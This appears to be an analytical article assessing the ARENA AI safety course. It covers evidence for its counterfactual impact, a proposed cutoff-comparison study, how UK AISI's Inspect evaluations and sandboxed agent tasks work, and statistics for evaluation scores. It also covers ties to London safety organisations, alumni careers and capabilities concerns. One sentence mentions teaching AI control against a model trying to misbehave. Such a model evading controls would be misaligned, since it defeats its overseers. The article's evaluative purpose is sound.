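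Part of the argument rests on ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford. At least four of its alumni have gone on to selective fellowships, two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one at Anthropic. The author suspects that all four had a very good chance of getting in without ARBOx. If ARBOx did help them, two weeks were enough, and ARENA needs to explain what its other three weeks add.

Four successes are weak evidence unless we know how many ARBOx participants applied. James Hindmarch, who leads the ARENA programme, however, thought they suggested that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. He also pointed out that ARBOx probably has a weaker reputation than ARENA, which makes signalling a less likely explanation for its alumni's success.

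Hindmarch said ARENA had also looked at what happened to applicants who didn't get a place, and found that attending had an effect for those on the margin of acceptance. He conceded that signalling could explain the effect. ARENA hasn't published this work, and Hindmarch didn't say how large the effect was, how many people were included or which outcome ARENA measured. If the finding is right, ARENA does more than pick people who would have succeeded anyway, at least near the cutoff, but the finding doesn't show that the exercises are responsible.

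The two disagreed less about sprints than it first appeared. Hindmarch expected four weeks of sprints to be more effective than the present course for people who already knew the material, but he doubted that enough such people would apply, because most people struggle to get through the exercises alone. He also thought another research programme would add less than another teaching programme, since there are already many more research programmes. The author replied that ARENA is clearly better than nothing and that they disagreed over whether sprints would be better still, and dropped an earlier claim that sprints would be easier to expand.

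An ARBOx organiser supported Hindmarch with survey results. Participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 on average for developing their technical skills, and gave much lower scores to statements about its value as a signal. But participants can judge what they learned more easily than how a selection panel will read their résumé. Of the 19 who answered a question about the course's length, 14 were happy with two weeks and five wanted longer.

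One person who had completed both ARENA and MATS agreed with the author. They thought most of ARENA's really valuable content would fit into a week, and that solving its exercises hadn't made them much better at research. They most valued the confidence to pursue research, the validation of being accepted, the friendships and the exposure to LISA. This is only one person's experience, but few people know both programmes better, and most of these benefits could remain if sprints replaced the exercises.

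MATS has the same difficulty explaining its own results. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their résumés.

### What comparison would settle it?

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including ARENA and MATS, and found that none had published results for a comparison group. She suggests comparing people who just got in with people who just missed out, because the two groups should be almost equally able. If s is an applicant's score, c the cutoff and Y the outcome, such as working in AI safety 18 months later, the effect of a place is

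lim(s↓c) E[Y | s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | s].

This is the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the average just below it. Programmes already have the scores, and many of the outcomes are public, but programmes would need a proper basis for using applicants' data this way.

ARENA's small cohorts are the main obstacle to comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff. Taking the ten applicants nearest the cutoff on each side in the five cohorts from 4.0 to 8.0 would give 50 in each group. If half of those below the cutoff succeeded anyway, about 77 per cent of those above it would have to succeed for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programmes.

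Even a large study of this kind would count signalling as part of ARENA's effect. To separate signalling from teaching, ARENA could give both groups the same short research task and have mentors mark the results without knowing who had attended. Nanda's application task would be a good model. Testing the proposal for sprints would also require comparing people who had all passed the same selection. ARENA could randomly assign accepted participants to exercises or sprints, then mark their research in the same way.

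Ryan Kidd of MATS is sceptical of randomising admissions to the programme. He argues that AI may reach human-level general ability within only a few years, so admitting even slightly weaker fellows could be a significant loss. This objection applies less to a trial comparing two teaching methods, because every accepted applicant would still get a place.

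## What links ARENA to the UK AI Security Institute and other London groups?

ARENA also tries to connect participants with employers, and UK AISI is a natural one for people who have learned to test AI models. ARENA teaches the institute's software, Inspect, in its evaluations week, and UK AISI staff spoke to every cohort from 5.0 to 8.0.

The relationship seems informal. In the acknowledgements of its reports on 4.0 to 8.0, ARENA mentions no grant, contract or partnership with UK AISI, and thanks only one funder, Open Philanthropy. Inspect is open source, so ARENA needs no agreement to teach it. The reports name no participant whom UK AISI later hired, although they name very few alumni.

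### How an Inspect evaluation works

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. According to the institute's *Inspect* documentation, users can choose from more than 200 ready-made evaluations or build their own from a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is usually a table of questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for marking. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by sending the question once or by running the model as an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer then marks the answer, for example by looking for an exact phrase or by asking a model to judge it.

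For a quiz of short factual questions, all this takes about a dozen lines of code. The choice of scorer still matters. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's tutorials, a model grades answers to questions about computer security. Unless the user picks another model, the model being tested grades its own answers.

Agent evaluations need more setup. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer. Inspect starts a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run commands without affecting the user's machine. The model chooses and runs a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer. The user can allow several attempts and limit the number of messages so that the agent doesn't run forever. The scorer only has to check whether the submission contains the hidden text.

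### How ARENA teaches evaluations

ARENA considered teaching evaluations in 2023 but held back. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the second cohort, lists evaluations among several subjects they wanted to cover later. They wanted to work with more experts first, and worried that good public teaching material on these subjects might also help people make AI more powerful.

ARENA 4.0 introduced the evaluations week in September 2024, four months after UK AISI released Inspect. ARENA said it added the week because evaluations had become crucial to AI safety and it knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. Participants learned to work out how a model might cause harm, use a model to generate test questions, run the tests in Inspect and build agents. Only 12 of the 33 participants filled in that week's feedback form. They rated the week 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0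 for usefulness, and their most common complaint was bugs in the code.

ARENA rebuilt its exercises on agents for 6.0 to run in Inspect, which it had come to regard as "the industry standard for evaluations". In 8.0 it added material on AI control, meaning ways to limit the harm a model could do even if it were trying to misbehave.

In ARENA 8.0, participants' average confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 during the evaluations week, the highest final score of the three main technical subjects. But they thought they could have learned this material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 weeks for interpretability and 3.3 for reinforcement learning. Across cohorts 5.0 to 8.0, only nine of 110 participants chose evaluations as their favourite part of the course. If the main benefit of coming to London is help with difficult material, participants seem to get less of it in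 the evaluations week than in the others.

ARENA also reported that the exercises felt less polished than earlier ones and gave less immediate feedback. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

### What a score of 70 per cent means

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Its score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test, and the standard error estimates how much it would vary with another set of the same kind. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

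√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 61 to 79 per cent. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

Now suppose another model gets 76 out of 100 on a different set of questions of the same kind. Its own standard error is about 4.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the models is

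√(4.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 6.3 points,

which is larger than the six-point gap. The second model may well be no better.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because neither can get an easier set. If only the second model is right on ten questions and only the first is right on four, the gap is still six points, but its standard error falls to about 3.7. Even then, the gap isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

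Related questions cause the opposite problem. If the 100 questions come from 20 passages, with five questions on each, and a model gets either all five right or all five wrong, it has in effect passed 14 tests out of 20, and the standard error is about 10 points instead of 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page lists an ordinary standard error among the built-in measures and also covers clustered standard errors, which allow for groups like these. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for contributors to a public collection of Inspect tests, treats accuracy and its standard error as the minimum to report when answers are either right or wrong.

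A baseline is a result to compare a score with. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25 per cent on average, so a score of 70 per cent is clearly better than chance. But if last year's model scored 68, 70 is hardly evidence of progress.

Inspect can calculate the standard error, but the user still has to choose the baseline, notice when questions are related and decide whether the test has enough questions. The 8.0 participants were asking for these skills, which would carry over to any other evaluation library.

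### Who comes to speak

ARENA's guest speakers usually give their talks during the week that covers their subject, and some return in the final week to give careers talks and take questions. The table lists speakers from UK AISI, Apollo Research and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety programmes. ARENA doesn't give talk titles, so the table shows only the week or whether the talk was about careers.

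| Cohort | UK AISI | Apollo Research | Arcadia Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Joseph Bloom (interpretability, careers); Shannon Yang (careers) | Marius Hobbhahn (evaluations, careers); Teun van der Weij (evaluations) | – |
| 6.0 | Cozmin Ududec (evaluations); Bloom (careers); Yang (careers) | Hobbhahn (evaluations, careers) | Justin Olive (evaluations) |
| 7.0 | Yang (careers) | Hobbhahn (evaluations, careers) | James Mann (evaluations) |
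| 8.0 | Jordan Taylor (interpretability) | Hobbhahn (evaluations, careers) | Olive (evaluations) |

ARENA didn't list the speakers for 4.0, but one participant in that cohort valued access to people from Apollo and UK AISI and the chance to learn what working there was like. ARENA added the careers talks in 5.0 after participants in 4.0 said the course had ended rather abruptly.

Hobbhahn has been the most regular of these visitors, speaking twice in each of the four cohorts. UK AISI sent three people to 6.0 but only one to each of the next two cohorts, and nobody from the institute gave a careers talk in 8.0. Several 8.0 participants still considered the evening talks among the most valuable parts of the programme for learning how different organisations do research and hire.

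Bloom was involved with ARENA well before he spoke there for UK AISI. In 2023, he and Paul Colognese mentored a capstone project in the second cohort, on a network that had learned to solve mazes but could end up pursuing the wrong goal. Bloom also met most of the participants individually to discuss their projects and independent research, and gave feedback on O'Rourke and McDougall's report. By May 2025 he was working at UK AISI and returned to ARENA to speak about interpretability and careers, then gave another careers talk that autumn. He kept his connection with ARENA after joining a government institute, but his mentoring and talks don't show that ARENA helped him get the job.

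### Other routes through London

Arcadia has a formal relationship with UK AISI, which ARENA seems to lack. Jay, Arcadia's head of technology and standards, explained in a forum comment that Arcadia ran Inspect Evals under a contract with UK AISI. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests and a separate project from Inspect itself. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* describes managing the collection through the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET), which Olive launched with Alexa Abbas. Olive had therefore worked closely on the tests people run in Inspect before speaking in the evaluations week.

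The collection has since passed to Generality Labs, a London non-profit, which *inspect-evals 0.30.0* names as the maintainer. The project now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Others can still report a problem and upload the records of a test that shows it. An ARENA graduate can't simply submit a new evaluation to get noticed, though finding a serious error might still help.

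Arcadia has also built an eight-member research team that works closely with UK AISI's alignment researchers. Draganov and Robertson explain in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* that Arcadia was already collaborating with UK AISI through ASET and LASR Labs. It then applied for funding from UK AISI's Alignment Project, proposing to hire researchers who would work with the institute.

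LASR Labs is a research programme in which teams of four write an academic paper with a supervisor. It suits people who hope to join a technical AI safety team within a year, so it is a plausible next step after ARENA. In an early call for applicants, Robertson reported that three people from the previous cohort were working at UK AISI and another was on OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team. LASR shares LISA's office with ARENA, and two ARBOx alumni later joined the programme, but there is no named example of someone who went from ARENA to LASR and then to UK AISI.

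There is less evidence of links to Pivotal and Apollo. Pivotal also works from LISA, but ARENA's reports on 4.0 to 8.0 don't mention any participant joining it. Nor do they name anyone Apollo hired, despite Hobbhahn's regular visits. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall hoped that some participants would eventually start their own organisations, but the later reports don't name any who did.

The clearest named case is Liza Tennant. She was completing a doctorate at University College London when she attended ARENA 5.0, where she gave her cohort a talk on reinforcement learning. By September 2025, less than four months after the course ended, she was a researcher at Google DeepMind and had returned to speak to the next cohort. She spoke again in 7.0 and 8.0. ARENA hasn't said when Google DeepMind offered her the job, and her doctorate may have mattered more than her five weeks at LISA.

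### What happens to participants' careers

On the last day of the course, ARENA asks participants about their job prospects. In the table below, confirmed roles are full-time positions in AI safety that were due to start or continue within about four months. The last column counts only the hiring processes that participants or ARENA attributed to the programme or to being at LISA.

| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed full-time roles | Hiring processes linked to ARENA or LISA |
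|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | – |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8, mostly offered before the course | – |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 |
| 7.0 | 29 | none listed | 1 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6, all offered before the course | 2 |

Of the 143 participants, 22 had a confirmed role, but at least half of those 22 already had their offers when they arrived. Many of the participants with offers in 5.0 wanted to prepare for the work, and some of their positions were doctoral places rather than ordinary jobs. ARENA hasn't said when the four people in 4.0 received their offers. One participant in 6.0 also found a part-time safety role as a result of the programme.

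ARENA calls the two linked hiring processes in 8.0 "counterfactual placements", meaning that they wouldn't have happened without the programme. "Placements" is an overstatement, because neither participant had yet been offered a job. Both attributed the start of the process to being at ARENA or LISA, which is useful evidence that the location can lead to an interview.

The end of a five-week course is also too early to judge its effect on careers. Another four people in 8.0 were in hiring processes they hadn't attributed to ARENA, eight were applying for roles and five planned to apply later. Some may have found work over the summer, possibly with help from people they met at LISA, and the last-day survey would not have recorded those jobs.

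O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact ARENA's second cohort after about six months to ask whether the programme had helped them get hired and whether they used its skills and contacts at work. But ARENA's reports on 4.0 to 8.0 rely on surveys from the beginning and end of each course and include no later follow-up of earlier cohorts.

About a year after ARENA's first cohort ended, McDougall wrote in an informal account that all five full-time participants had gone on to work he was excited about. Between them, they had done internships at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, joined MATS, worked on interpretability at the research group EleutherAI and received funding for independent research. This is encouraging, but it covers only five people, and McDougall was judging his own programme.

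### Does ARENA also train people to make AI more powerful?

One reader of the 2.0 report wrote that ARENA seemed to have trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". The concern is that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, could bring dangerous systems closer. OpenAI and Anthropic recruiters had contacted ARENA right after the second cohort to ask about promising participants. OpenAI hired one participant to join its dangerous capabilities evaluations team, not to do capabilities research.

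McDougall replied that the risk was important and that the report should have discussed it better. ARENA had looked for applicants who already knew about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. During the course, participants mixed with researchers from MATS, and they all chose capstone projects related to alignment, though ARENA hadn't strictly required it. The median participant put their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety at over 70 per cent. McDougall admitted that such answers might not predict what people would do, but he had got to know the participants and thought the risk was low.

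Another reader worried less about participants' intentions than about the jobs available to them. In this reader's view, safety work was less stable, paid less and had fewer openings, so people could end up in capabilities roles they would rather have avoided. Their first-year jobs might not reliably predict where they would be after two or three years.

McDougall cited the first cohort and the MLAB bootcamp to argue that these programmes also give people motivation and connections that draw them towards safety. He had left his job after MLAB even though he wasn't yet ready to apply for full-time alignment roles. He would change his mind if check-ins a year later found a significant share of former participants working on capabilities, but he didn't expect that.

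A participant from ARENA 2.0 then wrote that there was a good chance they would work on capabilities the following year. They preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had spent several months with little or no funding. If that continued they would need a job, and they thought capabilities work was better for them than quantitative trading or other work outside machine learning. They didn't blame ARENA. In their view, any programme that produces competent technical researchers also teaches them the skills for capabilities work, and McDougall had taken reasonable steps to steer people towards safety.

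This is only one person's account of the funding situation in 2023. But it is a problem for McDougall's reply, because this person already had the motivation that ARENA selects for. They needed a paid job in safety, which more careful admissions wouldn't have given them. After the 7.0 cohort, ARENA still described the job market in technical AI safety as highly competitive.
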